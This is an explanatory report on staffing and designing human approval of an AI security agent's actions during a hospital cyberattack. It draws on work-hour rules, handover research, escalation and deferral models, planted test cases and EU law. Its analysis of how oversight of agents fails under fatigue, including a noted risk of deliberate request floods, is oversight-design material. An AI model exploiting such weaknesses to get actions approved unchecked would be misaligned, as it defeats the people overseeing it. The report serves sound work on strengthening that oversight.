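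A cap on consecutive nights addresses sleep loss that builds up. *Safe limits on work hours for the nursing profession* gives pooled estimates in which the risk of an accident is 6% higher on the second night than on the first, 17% higher on the third and 36% higher on the fourth. The rise over successive day shifts is about half as large, reaching 17% on the fourth. These estimates cover accidents, not wrong decisions, and other research found no such build-up. Terzi and colleagues recommend that French intensive care doctors work no more than four nights a month, but that limit is expert opinion and is partly meant to prevent burnout.

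Minimum rest between shifts protects sleep. The nursing review calls a gap of less than 11 hours a "quick return" and links such gaps to more sick leave. The FAA requires 10 hours between most shifts, so its rule permits quick returns. A controller has to travel home, eat, sleep and travel back within those 10 hours.

### Short turns, naps, smaller queues and changes of task

Short turns at the screen are meant to limit the fatigue that builds up with time on a task. In one pooled analysis cited in the nursing review, breaks every two hours significantly reduced the risk of accidents, and another study found that even breaks of under 30 minutes delayed injuries. The case for short turns is less clear for decisions made at a screen, because mammography readers who set their own pace lost little or no accuracy over 200 cases.

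The rules for airport screeners reflect this difference. Under the European Union's 2015 aviation security regulation, people who check cabin baggage by X-ray should normally look at images for no more than 20 minutes and then stop for at least ten, but this applies only when the flow of images is uninterrupted. An understaffed team could likewise let reviewers choose their own breaks on quiet days and enforce breaks when requests arrive without a pause. The FAA leaves more to judgement, telling supervisors to share breaks fairly and keep them "of a reasonable duration".

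Planned naps address sleep loss during the night. The nursing review describes a study that tracked the sleep of 128 residents with wrist sensors and estimated from their sleep patterns that those on nights were impaired for nearly half their working hours. Measures such as 30-minute naps and replacing 24-hour shifts with 12-hour ones cut the impaired share of waking time to below 2%. That figure reflects several measures together, so it doesn't show the effect of naps alone, and the study didn't count errors.

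Regulators disagree about sleeping at work. US nuclear plants need not count a break toward a worker's hours if it offers a real opportunity to nap in a suitable place. The FAA forbids supervisors to let anyone sleep during assigned duties. A reviewer who naps should have time to wake up properly before approving anything, since people are often groggy for a while afterwards.

Caps on the number of items address workload and have some support from the higher error rates that Ivanovic and colleagues found on busy radiology shifts, but nobody has established a safe number. Terzi and colleagues suggest a limit of six intensive care beds per doctor by day and 14 at night. They also cite a British study of almost 50,000 patients in which the number of patients per doctor was associated with deaths, but they think the ratio affects mortality only at its extremes. The higher night limit makes sense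 if most of the work happens by day, but an intruder may prefer the night, so a review team shouldn't assume it can halve its staff then.

A cap on requests per reviewer also requires a plan for the excess. If 2,160 requests arrive in a 12-hour shift and each reviewer may handle 400, the team needs six reviewers. With only three on duty, 960 requests wait, run without approval or are refused automatically.

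Alternating tasks addresses approval fatigue and, over a longer period, the loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same work. An analyst might approve an agent's log searches for two hours, then search logs by hand for one. This would keep the analyst in practice and might turn up something the agent missed. The proposal comes from research on automation, and Mitchell and colleagues did not test it on people reviewing agents.

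### Rules that loosen in an emergency

Several industries with strict limits on working hours relax them when staff are short or the danger is greatest.

| Workers | Normal rule | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| US air traffic controllers | 12 hours off before and after a midnight shift | The FAA suspended the rest before the shift for 2026 |
| US nuclear operators | At most 16 hours in any 24, 26 in any 48 and 72 in any seven days, plus a 54-hour weekly average or minimum days off | Fewer days off for the first 60 days of a reactor outage |
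| US nuclear security staff | The same limits on hours | No weekly average or minimum days off for the first 60 days of a raised threat |
| All these nuclear staff | As above | No limits during a declared plant emergency |
| US wildfire crews | One hour of rest for every two of work or travel | Longer shifts if the incident commander justifies them in writing |

The controllers' rest rule was fully in force for barely a year. In 2024 the FAA and the union agreed that controllers would have 10 hours to rest between shifts, or 12 on either side of a midnight shift (FAA, 2024). A panel of three sleep experts, including Czeisler, praised the agreement. In July 2025 the union told its members that both sides had decided to pause the 12-hour rest before midnight shifts because facilities had too few people to schedule it (NATCA, *2026 BWS Fatigue Rules Update*, 2025). The FAA's *Basic Watch Schedules*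 (2025) put the pause into effect until 31 December 2026. Controllers still get 12 hours off after a midnight shift, which helps them recover but doesn't prepare them for the shift itself.

Overtime rose from 4.5% of controllers' hours in 2019 to 7.3% in 2025. The FAA calls this level far beyond reasonable use and warns that chronic overtime causes fatigue and makes people leave. A staff shortage had therefore lengthened controllers' hours and removed one of the protections against long hours.

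Nuclear plants relax their work-hour limits in stages. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 26.205 Work hours* requires at least ten hours off between most work periods and 34 consecutive hours off in any nine days. During an outage or a raised threat, these breaks and the daily and weekly maximums stay in force, and only the longer-term limits loosen. A guard may then work up to 72 hours a week for 60 days. The exception can last longer only if the guard has worked some weeks of 48 hours or less during that time, and each such week extends it by one week. Security teams could adopt the same rule for extensions, since it forces some recovery before the crisis ends.

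The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 26.207 Waivers and exceptions* lifts all of these limits during a declared emergency at the plant. In less serious cases, a plant can waive a limit for one person. A supervisor must first assess that person, normally face to face, no more than four hours before the extra work begins, and must consider the past 14 days of work, the time of day and whether fatigue could affect the most dangerous tasks. Having someone else decide is sensible because tired people are poor judges of their own condition, but in a long incident the supervisor may be just as tired.

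During the pandemic, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission offered plants exemptions from its work-hour limits if they managed fatigue in other ways (NRC's *10 CFR Part 26 Work Hour Requirements*). By April 2020 it had allowed six plants to schedule 12-hour days for two weeks without a day off, and up to 86 hours of work a week, Bloomberg reported in *New Rules for Nuclear Plant Workers*. In June 2026 the commission proposed a standing exception of up to 60 days for events that force staff to stay on site, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

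Such exceptions can be reasonable, because an exhausted operator is usually better than none. But they show only that regulators thought the alternatives were worse, not that people can work these hours safely. An organisation approving AI actions has an option that reactor operators lack, because it can often stop the agent.

### The cost of a handover

Shorter shifts and shorter turns at the screen both make handovers more frequent. In a single guideline, Terzi and colleagues limit doctors to 16 hours at a stretch and recommend limiting the number of doctors who look after each patient, to preserve continuity. Good handovers make it easier to keep to both limits.

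The best-known evidence comes from I-PASS, a programme for handovers between residents in nine North American children's hospitals. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) describes the programme. Residents learned to give the severity of each patient's illness, a summary, a list of actions, and a plan for what might go wrong. The person taking over then repeated the main points back. The hospitals also introduced a structured written document, training, and observation with feedback.

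The researchers compared 10,740 admissions from before and after the change. Medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable injuries fell from 4.7 to 3.3. Unpreventable injuries barely changed, as one would expect if the handovers caused the improvement. Spoken handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

I-PASS had no comparison group over the same period, so other changes at the hospitals could explain part of the fall in errors. Errors fell clearly at only six of the nine hospitals. I-PASS also improved handovers without changing how many there were, so it doesn't show that good handovers offset the harm of having more of them.

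The same structure would suit reviewers of AI actions, with some additions:

- **Severity:** which systems would do the most damage if the agent got them wrong, such as the hospital's medication server.
- **Summary:** what the intruder has done, what the agent is trying to do and which parts of its plan people have approved.
- **Actions:** requests still waiting, and approved commands that are still running.
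- **Warnings:** facts that the approval screen leaves out, such as the failed backup of db-04, and requests that someone has already refused, in case the agent tries another route.
- **Repeating back:** the new reviewer states which requests they would refuse and why.

Handing over twelve open incidents at two and a half minutes each would take half an hour, while requests keep arriving. US nuclear plants may exclude the time needed for a safe shift handover from a worker's counted hours, so that people don't rush it to stay within the limit. A review team could also stagger its shift changes. If three reviewers start at different times, two people who know the incident remain on duty whenever the third is replaced.

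### Borrowing reviewers

An on-call pool is the quickest reserve, but being on call can disrupt the rest its members need. Under US nuclear rules, up to about 30 minutes of unscheduled work from home, such as a phone call, doesn't count as interrupting someone's break. A ten-minute call at 3 a.m. is therefore allowed during a break, even though the person may lose an hour of sleep before a day shift. It is better to divide the pool each night into people who may be called and people who may not.

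Cross-trained colleagues need more preparation. The FAA hires controllers two to three years before it expects to need them, and counts a trainee as less than a full controller when it measures a facility's staffing. Learning to approve commands probably takes less time than learning to control air traffic, but competence still matters, as it seemed to for the programmers who checked an agent's code. Borrowed staff can also slow the team down, because experienced reviewers have to answer their questions.

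A borrowed reviewer may lack familiarity with the case as well as skill. In 2006, Szklo-Coxe found little research on how the organisation of residents' work affects preventable harm, but named a study of cross-coverage, in which a doctor from another team temporarily looks after a patient, as a notable exception. *Does Housestaff Discontinuity of Care Increase the Risk for Preventable Adverse Events?* (Petersen and colleagues, 1994) found that 26% of patients with preventable injuries were under a covering doctor at the time, compared with 12% of similar patients without such injuries. The covering doctors were residents in the same hospital, so unfamiliarity with the patient is a likelier cause than lack of ability. However, cross-coverage tends to happen at night, so fatigue or thin staffing may explain part of the difference.

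This suggests giving borrowed reviewers the routine requests and leaving those that depend on the incident's history to people who have followed it. Managers should also be careful about borrowing the engineers who run the agent. They know it best, but Mitchell and colleagues advise against reviewers who benefit when the agent's output is approved.

Mutual aid between organisations works well when their emergencies come at different times. Suppose each of ten hospitals has a 10% chance of a cyber crisis in a given month and would need four extra reviewers. Keeping separate reserves would take 40 people. If the crises are independent, a shared pool of 12 would be enough in about 99% of months, because three or fewer hospitals would need help. But if one campaign hits all ten, the same pool covers only three. The autumn of 2026 was closer to this second case, and response firms turned victims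 away.

Wildfire agencies can send crews across the country because fires are usually regional. US guidelines normally limit an assignment to 14 days, not counting travel, so agencies plan relief for borrowed crews from the start.

### Two weeks at three times the normal volume

Suppose the hospital has eight reviewers who work 12-hour shifts, with two on duty at all times. Each averages 42 hours a week. Normally 60 requests arrive per hour and each takes 30 seconds to check, so one reviewer can handle them all while the other does other work.

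Then an attack triples the volume to 180 requests an hour, which take 90 minutes to check. If both reviewers work without a break, each is busy 75% of the time and requests wait about 40 seconds on average. If each takes one hour off in three, the pair can check only 160 requests an hour. The queue grows by 240 requests per shift, and the next pair can't clear it.

A third reviewer on each shift would keep two people at the screen while the third rests. Eight-hour shifts would then take nine people a day, but the team has only eight, so it has to keep its 12-hour shifts and work more of them. The manager splits the team into a day crew and a night crew of four people each, so that nobody switches between days and nights during the fortnight. Each crew follows this roster.

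| Reviewer | Days off | Shifts in two weeks | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 8, 12 | 11 | 132 |
| B | 1, 5, 9, 13 | 10 | 120 |
| C | 2, 6, 10, 14 | 10 | 120 |
| D | 3, 7, 11 | 11 | 132 |

Nobody works more than three shifts in a row, and each day off gives 36 hours of rest. Reviewers spend eight hours of each shift at the screen, and those on nights can nap during an hour off. In some seven-day periods a reviewer works six shifts, which total 72 hours without handovers, exactly the US nuclear limit. Reviewers average 63 hours a week, above the normal nuclear limit of 54, so a nuclear plant could run this roster only under an exception or by cutting hours later. The roster would also break the FAA's ten-hour rule, because two people are still approving commands in the last two hours of every shift.

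Even this roster doesn't lighten the work. Each reviewer handles 720 requests per shift instead of 360 and works 50% more shifts, which triples their total. Rearranging the shifts can't change this, because the same eight people have three times as many requests to handle.

The roster also has no spare person. If each reviewer has a 10% chance of falling ill during the fortnight, the chance that at least one does is 57%. If someone on the night crew falls ill and the others keep their days off, only two people are on duty on three nights out of four, and about 240 requests are waiting by the morning after each of those nights. A new request at that point waits an hour, and the day crew needs four hours to catch up. If the others give up their days off instead, they pass 72 hours of work on the seventh night.

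Slower checking would overload the roster even if everyone were healthy. An increase in work per incident like the one Sophos saw would lengthen each check to about 37 seconds and raise the average wait from 40 seconds to three and a half minutes. At 40 seconds per check, the two people at the screen would have no spare time, and the queue would grow without limit. Tired reviewers facing unfamiliar requests could easily slow down that much, or keep up only by checking less carefully.

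If the attack continues into a third week, the team's members have to work shorter weeks to offset the long hours they have already worked. To meet a 54-hour average over six weeks, A and D in each crew could work no more than 48 hours a week for the next four weeks, and B and C no more than 51. Keeping three people on every shift would take a team of 11 if everyone worked about 49.5 hours a week, or 12 if they returned to 42. With its original eight people and two on duty, the team could give everyone breaks again only if the agent's requests fell to about 120 an hour, a third fewer than during the attack.

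## Designing approval procedures for overloaded reviewers

An approval procedure determines which actions reach a person, what that person sees, and what happens to requests that nobody has time to check. An organisation can change the procedure within days, while new reviewers may take months to find and train. But most of the evidence on such procedures comes from simulations or from work without AI agents, and nobody seems to have tested them with tired reviewers in a real emergency.

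### How many actions to escalate

Turan's argument that an organisation can escalate too much rests on a formula for how reviewers tire. A reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first C reviews, then gets worse by two percentage points per review until they catch only 20%:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here r is the chance of catching a dangerous action after ℓ reviews. If C is 25, the reviewer catches 100% of dangerous actions at the 25th review, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards. The average over 100 reviews is about 56%.

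In this model, a harmless request does damage by pushing every later request one place down the queue. Letting an action run without review avoids this, but the reviewer then can't catch the action if it is dangerous. To find the best balance, Turan scored the risk of 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, using fixed rules for clear cases and an AI model for the rest. Actions above a cut-off went to the simulated reviewer, and the others ran without review.

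| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, escalating 64% of the actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% for escalating everything. Turan assumed the fatigue curve, so these results depend on reviewers tiring that way. If reviewers stayed equally accurate all day, escalating everything would stop the largest number of dangerous actions. The English mammography readers came fairly close to that consistency over 200 cases. Anthropic's testers got worse after 50 prompts, but even at the start they refused only about 17% of dangerous commands, so Turan's assumption that a fresh reviewer is perfect is far too optimistic.

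The table also gives some support for protecting reviewers from fatigue. With a capacity of 50, escalating everything lets 39% of dangerous actions through, slightly fewer than the best cut-off lets through with a capacity of 25. If rest and breaks could double a reviewer's capacity, they would help about as much as the filter. The model can't show whether they could, because its reviewer never recovers.

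The 64% is unsuitable for a real system. Most real requests are harmless, whereas Turan labelled 83 of the 125 actions dangerous, so the best share to escalate is probably much lower in practice. Turan also chose mostly difficult cases. The scoring system could catch every dangerous action only by escalating nearly all the safe ones too.

There may be no correct list of dangerous actions. Turan had an AI model label the same 125 actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. It labelled 45 safe as the "cautious" reviewer and 87 safe as the "pragmatic" one. Human reviewers might agree more or less than this. Either way, an organisation has to choose how much risk to accept, and it is better to do that before a crisis than when reviewers are already tired.

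### Sending fewer cases to a tiring reviewer

If the cut-off for human review is fixed, a reviewer gets the same kinds of request at the end of a shift as at the start. Researchers in "learning to defer" train software to choose which cases to handle automatically and which to send to a human expert. Two recent systems adjust that choice as the expert's performance changes.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, describe a system called FALCON that counts how many cases the expert has handled. They train it on simulated experts who improve during a short warm-up and later get worse. After the warm-up, accuracy follows an S-shaped decline:

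accuracy = lowest + (peak − lowest) / (1 + e^(k(n − m)))

In this formula, n is the number of cases handled, m is the midpoint of the decline, and k is its steepness. Under one of the settings, in a session of 200 cases, the expert starts at 80% accuracy and peaks at 95% by the fifth case. Accuracy is still 89% at the 80th case but falls to about 73% at the 100th and 56% at the 120th. The training rewards correct final decisions while keeping the expert's share of the cases within set limits.

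Mou and colleagues use the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers instead of a count. This requires no assumption about how accuracy declines, so the software can also adapt to someone who recovers after lunch. But the record is updated only when the software sends the expert a case and somebody later verifies the answer. If the software stops sending cases to a tired expert, the record stops updating, and the software may not detect that the expert has recovered.

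Both systems did better than software that assumes experts' accuracy is constant, though only in tests with simulated experts. Mou and colleagues based some of their simulated experts on the accuracy of real image labellers. FALCON's count also resets between sessions, so it would treat an analyst working a fifth consecutive night as rested.

Both systems would need changes to suit approvals because they are designed to maximize the share of correct decisions, which is a poor goal when harmful requests are rare. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, software that approved everything would be right 99% of the time, slightly more often than the careful reviewer who stopped nine of the ten harmful actions. Software for approvals would have to count a missed harmful action as much worse than a false alarm.

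Both systems also assume that either the expert or the AI must decide each case immediately. If every reviewer is exhausted at the height of the crisis, the AI makes more of the decisions, possibly including the most consequential ones. For actions too dangerous to automate, an approval system also needs to be able to delay the decision.

### Five ways to arrange an approval

The following procedures can be combined, and most organisations would probably use several.

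| Procedure | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rank actions by harm and reversibility | A current list of systems and tested ways to undo each action | A dangerous action looks routine |
| Approve plans instead of steps | Plans that name every target, and software that enforces them | The plan leaves out the dangerous fact, or the facts change |
| Run automated checks first | Reliable data for simple rules, or a well-tested classifier | The reviewer misses the same actions as the check |
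| Use two independent reviewers | Twice the reviewing time | Both lack the same information, or both hurry |
| Judge before seeing the AI's recommendation | Time, and enough information to form a view | Reviewers rush their own judgement to get through the queue |

Ranking actions by risk is probably the best first step, because it shortens the queue without requiring reviewers to work faster. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) propose letting automated rules handle low-risk actions that are easy to undo. People would still review any action that is irreversible, unfamiliar or high-impact, that affects outsiders, or that the system has low confidence in.

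A ranking based only on the type of command would fail for db-04, because reinstalling a server is easy to undo if its backup works and impossible if it doesn't. The ranking also has to include the state of the backup. Mitchell and colleagues would automate this kind of check. A rule could allow a reinstall only if the server's last backup succeeded and someone has recently tested it. The rule would have flagged db-04, and the request could have displayed the reason.

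In Anthropic's experiment, people caught few of the dangerous commands that the company's AI classifier missed. A simple rule about backups would probably complement a reviewer better than such a classifier, because it provides a fact the reviewer would otherwise have to look up.

Approving a plan protects against mistakes only if the plan is specific and software enforces it. If the plan is "Reinstall all compromised servers", the agent still decides which servers count. With "Reinstall these six servers, provided each has a tested backup from last night", software can block a seventh server or one whose backup has failed, and the agent has to ask again if it finds more infected machines. Approving a batch of finished changes works similarly, but only when the agent can prepare them on a copy before any take effect.

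Requiring a second reviewer for each request can let more harmful actions through when time is short. Suppose one reviewer catches 60% of harmful actions. Two such reviewers would catch 84% if their errors were independent, since 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. Without extra staff, though, each reviewer has half as much time per request. If hurrying cuts each reviewer's catch rate to 35%, the pair catches only 58%, slightly less than one unhurried reviewer. The second review helps only if each hurried reviewer still catches more than about 37%.

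Requiring two reviewers only for irreversible actions avoids most of the extra work of reviewing in pairs. If 5% of requests need two reviewers, total work rises by 5%. Pairs also block more harmless actions, because either reviewer can refuse. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 2% of harmless actions, the pair wrongly refuses about 4%.

The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes two ways to organise a pair of reviewers. They can work in sequence, with one making a decision and the other confirming or challenging it, which suits work that allows time for reflection. They can also work in parallel, each deciding without knowing the other's answer, so that neither influences the other. The briefing suggests the parallel arrangement for fast, safety-critical jobs such as air traffic control.

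Even two reviewers working in parallel will make the same mistake if both see only the request "wipe and reinstall server db-04". A pharmacist who knows what is stored on the server might be a more useful second reviewer than another security analyst.

Asking reviewers to form their own judgement before they see the AI's suggestion is meant to reduce its influence on them. The EDPS gives the example of radiologists who record their own reading before the AI's appears, and suggests the method for non-urgent tasks. Mitchell and colleagues add that the recorded judgement can later help auditors see how much the AI changed people's minds.

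The method needs adapting for approvals, since reviewers must see an action before they can approve it. The screen could first display the server's alerts, purpose and last backup, and ask the reviewer what they would do. It would reveal the agent's proposal only after they answered. This would probably take minutes instead of seconds, so it makes sense for a few finely balanced decisions each shift, such as whether to shut down a system that patients depend on. Those are also the decisions on which the analysts in Anthropic's farming trial mostly followed the agent.

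### Planted test cases and reliance drills

A team that changes its procedure during a crisis needs to know whether reviewers still catch harmful actions. It can measure this directly by planting test cases, and approving one does no damage if the software then discards it. Airport scanners similarly project fictional weapons into images of real bags. The EDPS notes that screeners learn immediately whether they caught the item, which may help them stay alert.

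Reid and colleagues suggest comparing how well people judge cases when they have plenty of time and when they have a normal workload. The difference is an estimate of how much the workload lowers the catch rate. If reviewers miss many cases even with plenty of time, the team has a problem with skills or information that a lighter workload won't fix.

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose a different test. In a reliance drill, an organisation deliberately makes an AI system give worse advice than its user could manage alone, and sees whether the user follows it. They compare this to the fake scam emails that many companies send their own employees. The organisers have to:

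- choose a mistake that is important but not too obvious;
- decide whether they can stop the drill before it does damage;
- check afterwards that nobody acted on the bad advice;
- explain the drill to the user, who might otherwise start rejecting good advice too.

Hunter and colleagues advise against realistic live drills when time is short, decisions are irreversible or there are few other safeguards, all of which are common in a cyberattack. They suggest using a separate training environment when the risk is too high, or letting staff suspend the drills. A security team should therefore run its drills before a crisis. During a crisis, planted requests are safer than live drills because the software discards them, but the software should reveal each one as soon as the reviewer has decided. Otherwise someone may waste an hour investigating a fake attack.

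The number of test cases limits what a team can learn. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from p₁ to p₂, using the usual 5% significance level, a team needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

test cases before the crisis and the same number during it. In the earlier staffing example, the hospital received 180 requests an hour, or 4,320 a day. Planting one test case for every 200 requests would give about 22 a day.

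| Fall in catch rate | Test cases needed in each period | Days of the crisis needed to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| From 80% to 75% | about 1,100 | 51 |
| From 80% to 70% | about 290 | 13 |
| From 80% to 60% | about 80 | 4 |
| From 80% to 50% | about 40 | 2 |

The hospital could detect a collapse in its catch rate within days, but it would need almost the whole fortnight to detect a fall of ten percentage points. A team with no results from before the crisis can measure its current catch rate but can't tell how far that rate has fallen.

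Planting more test cases gives results sooner, but those results are less representative of ordinary work. If 1% of real requests are harmful, one test case per 200 requests raises the share that look harmful to about 1.5%. One per 20 would raise it to about 6%, and reviewers would probably do better on the test than in ordinary work, where harmful requests are rarer.

Results for individual reviewers take much longer to collect. Someone who handles 720 requests in a shift would see about four test cases, so collecting 80 would take 20 shifts or more. Even a reviewer who catches 80% of test cases would miss at least one of four in 59% of shifts. A single miss might justify a short break, as Mitchell and colleagues propose, but it is weak evidence that the reviewer needs retraining.

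Managers can also look for warning signs in how reviewers handle each real request, without knowing whether the request was harmful. Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking whether reviewers spend longer on complicated actions and look up more information when the stakes rise. If nobody has opened the backup page for three hours, a manager should probably worry. These signs are easy to misread, since an expert may decide quickly and well. They are also easy to fake, since a reviewer who has to spend 30 seconds on each request can leave it on the screen without reading it.

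### When the queue exceeds capacity

Without a rule for a full queue, reviewers will tend to hurry, possibly without anyone noticing. Reid and colleagues propose capping the number of reviews each person does in a given period, with a separate cap for each level of risk. If the load exceeds the cap, the system has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers.

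Suppose two reviewers each take 45 seconds to check a request. Together they can handle 160 requests an hour, but 180 arrive. To keep waits reasonably short, the manager wants each reviewer busy no more than 85% of the time, which allows 136 requests an hour. The other 44 have to be handled elsewhere or prevented.

Holding actions for later review is the safest choice when delay would do little harm. A held request should not be approved automatically when a timer runs out. The agent also has to check the facts again before acting, because a command that was harmless when requested may have become harmful during the wait.

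**Letting reversible actions run** without prior approval suits work such as quarantining an inbox. People can check a sample afterwards, but the EDPS warns that this finds mistakes only after they have taken effect, and may never find those outside the sample. The team also needs to limit how many actions run at once, because isolating 400 computers together could close a hospital, even though isolating one is easy to undo.

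**Narrowing what the AI may do** leaves reviewers with fewer requests. The hospital could withdraw the agent's permission to rebuild servers while still letting it read logs and trace the intruder. People would then have to rebuild the servers themselves, so this helps only if the work can wait or doing it by hand takes less time than reviewing the agent's requests.

A flood of requests can also be deliberate, so a full queue should never lead to automatic approval of dangerous actions.

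A simple comparison can help a team choose between waiting for a review and letting an action run. Let p be the probability that the action is harmful, L the loss if a harmful action runs, and h the reviewer's catch rate. Let W be the cost of each hour of delay and t the expected wait in hours. Waiting is worthwhile if

h × p × L > W × t

The left side is the loss that review is expected to prevent, and the right side is the loss caused by the delay. The formula omits harmless actions that the reviewer wrongly refuses. Including them would weaken the case for waiting.

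Delay does harm when, for example, a computer on a hospital ward has started encrypting files and the agent proposes to disconnect it from the network. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the agent is wrong, in which case a nurse has to use another computer for an hour, a loss of 10 units. If reviewers catch 80% of such errors, the review would prevent an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.05 × 10, or 0.4 units. If the infection does 50 units of damage an hour by spreading, waiting half an hour for review allows 25 units of damage. The agent should act at once, and a person can reconnect the computer later if necessary.

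Wiping db-04 is different if the team has already disconnected it from the network and the pharmacy is working from a read-only copy. Suppose the wipe has a 1% chance of destroying the only full set of medication records, a loss of 10,000 units. A reviewer who catches 80% of such errors would prevent an expected loss of 80 units. If working from the copy causes a loss of five units an hour, waiting eight hours until morning would lose 40. Holding the request is therefore better, and would remain worthwhile for up to 16 hours.

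These numbers are invented, and a team in a crisis could only guess at the real ones, but the order of the steps matters more than the exact figures. Cutting db-04 off stopped the intruder from using it, so the wipe was no longer urgent. An agent could often take a small, reversible step first and leave the irreversible one for a rested reviewer. This works only if the first step is small. If the pharmacy had no copy of the medication records, cutting off db-04 would immediately leave staff without them, and a person would need to approve that step too.

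The team should write these rules before it needs them and name someone who can put them into effect. That person should also set an end date, because a temporary exception made in the first week can easily become the normal procedure by the fourth.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems the Act classes as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use and remain aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to stop the system in a safe state (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 14*).

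The Article requires a minimum number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt from this requirement.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment dated 8 July and published on 24 July, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives two new dates:

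- **2 December 2027** for the systems listed in Annex III of the Act. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* mentions biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services.
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI built into products that already have to meet EU safety rules, which Annex I lists.

A security agent like the hospital's may fall outside both groups, in which case Article 14 would not cover it at all.

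Even where the Article applies, it sets no maximum workload, no limit on shifts and no minimum catch rate. A company could give one person a stop button and 480 requests an hour without breaking any numerical limit, although it would struggle to argue that this was effective oversight. Official technical standards might eventually be more specific. By October 2026 the EU had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the delay in producing standards was one of its reasons for postponing the rules.

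The duty to allow a safe stop also matters when the approval queue is full. Pausing an agent halfway through reinstalling a server could leave the server unusable, so developers need to define points at which the agent can stop without making matters worse.

The EDPS gives practical advice in its briefing and says it isn't interpreting the law. It argues that overseers need enough time, relevant information, a way to intervene and the authority to use it. They also have to want to prevent harm, which is harder if their employer rewards speed.

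The briefing's example from Poland shows that legal authority to override an algorithm can have little effect in practice. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three groups that received different amounts of help. Employment advisers were officially allowed to change its decisions, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to step in. Some managers discouraged or banned changes.

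The EDPS also warns against scapegoating the reviewer. After a failure, it says investigators should ask why the organisation let alerts build up to an unmanageable level, not only why one person missed an alert. If someone approved the wipe of db-04, the hospital would need to find out why the failed backup was left out of the request, how many other requests were waiting, and who had decided that one tired person could approve it alone.
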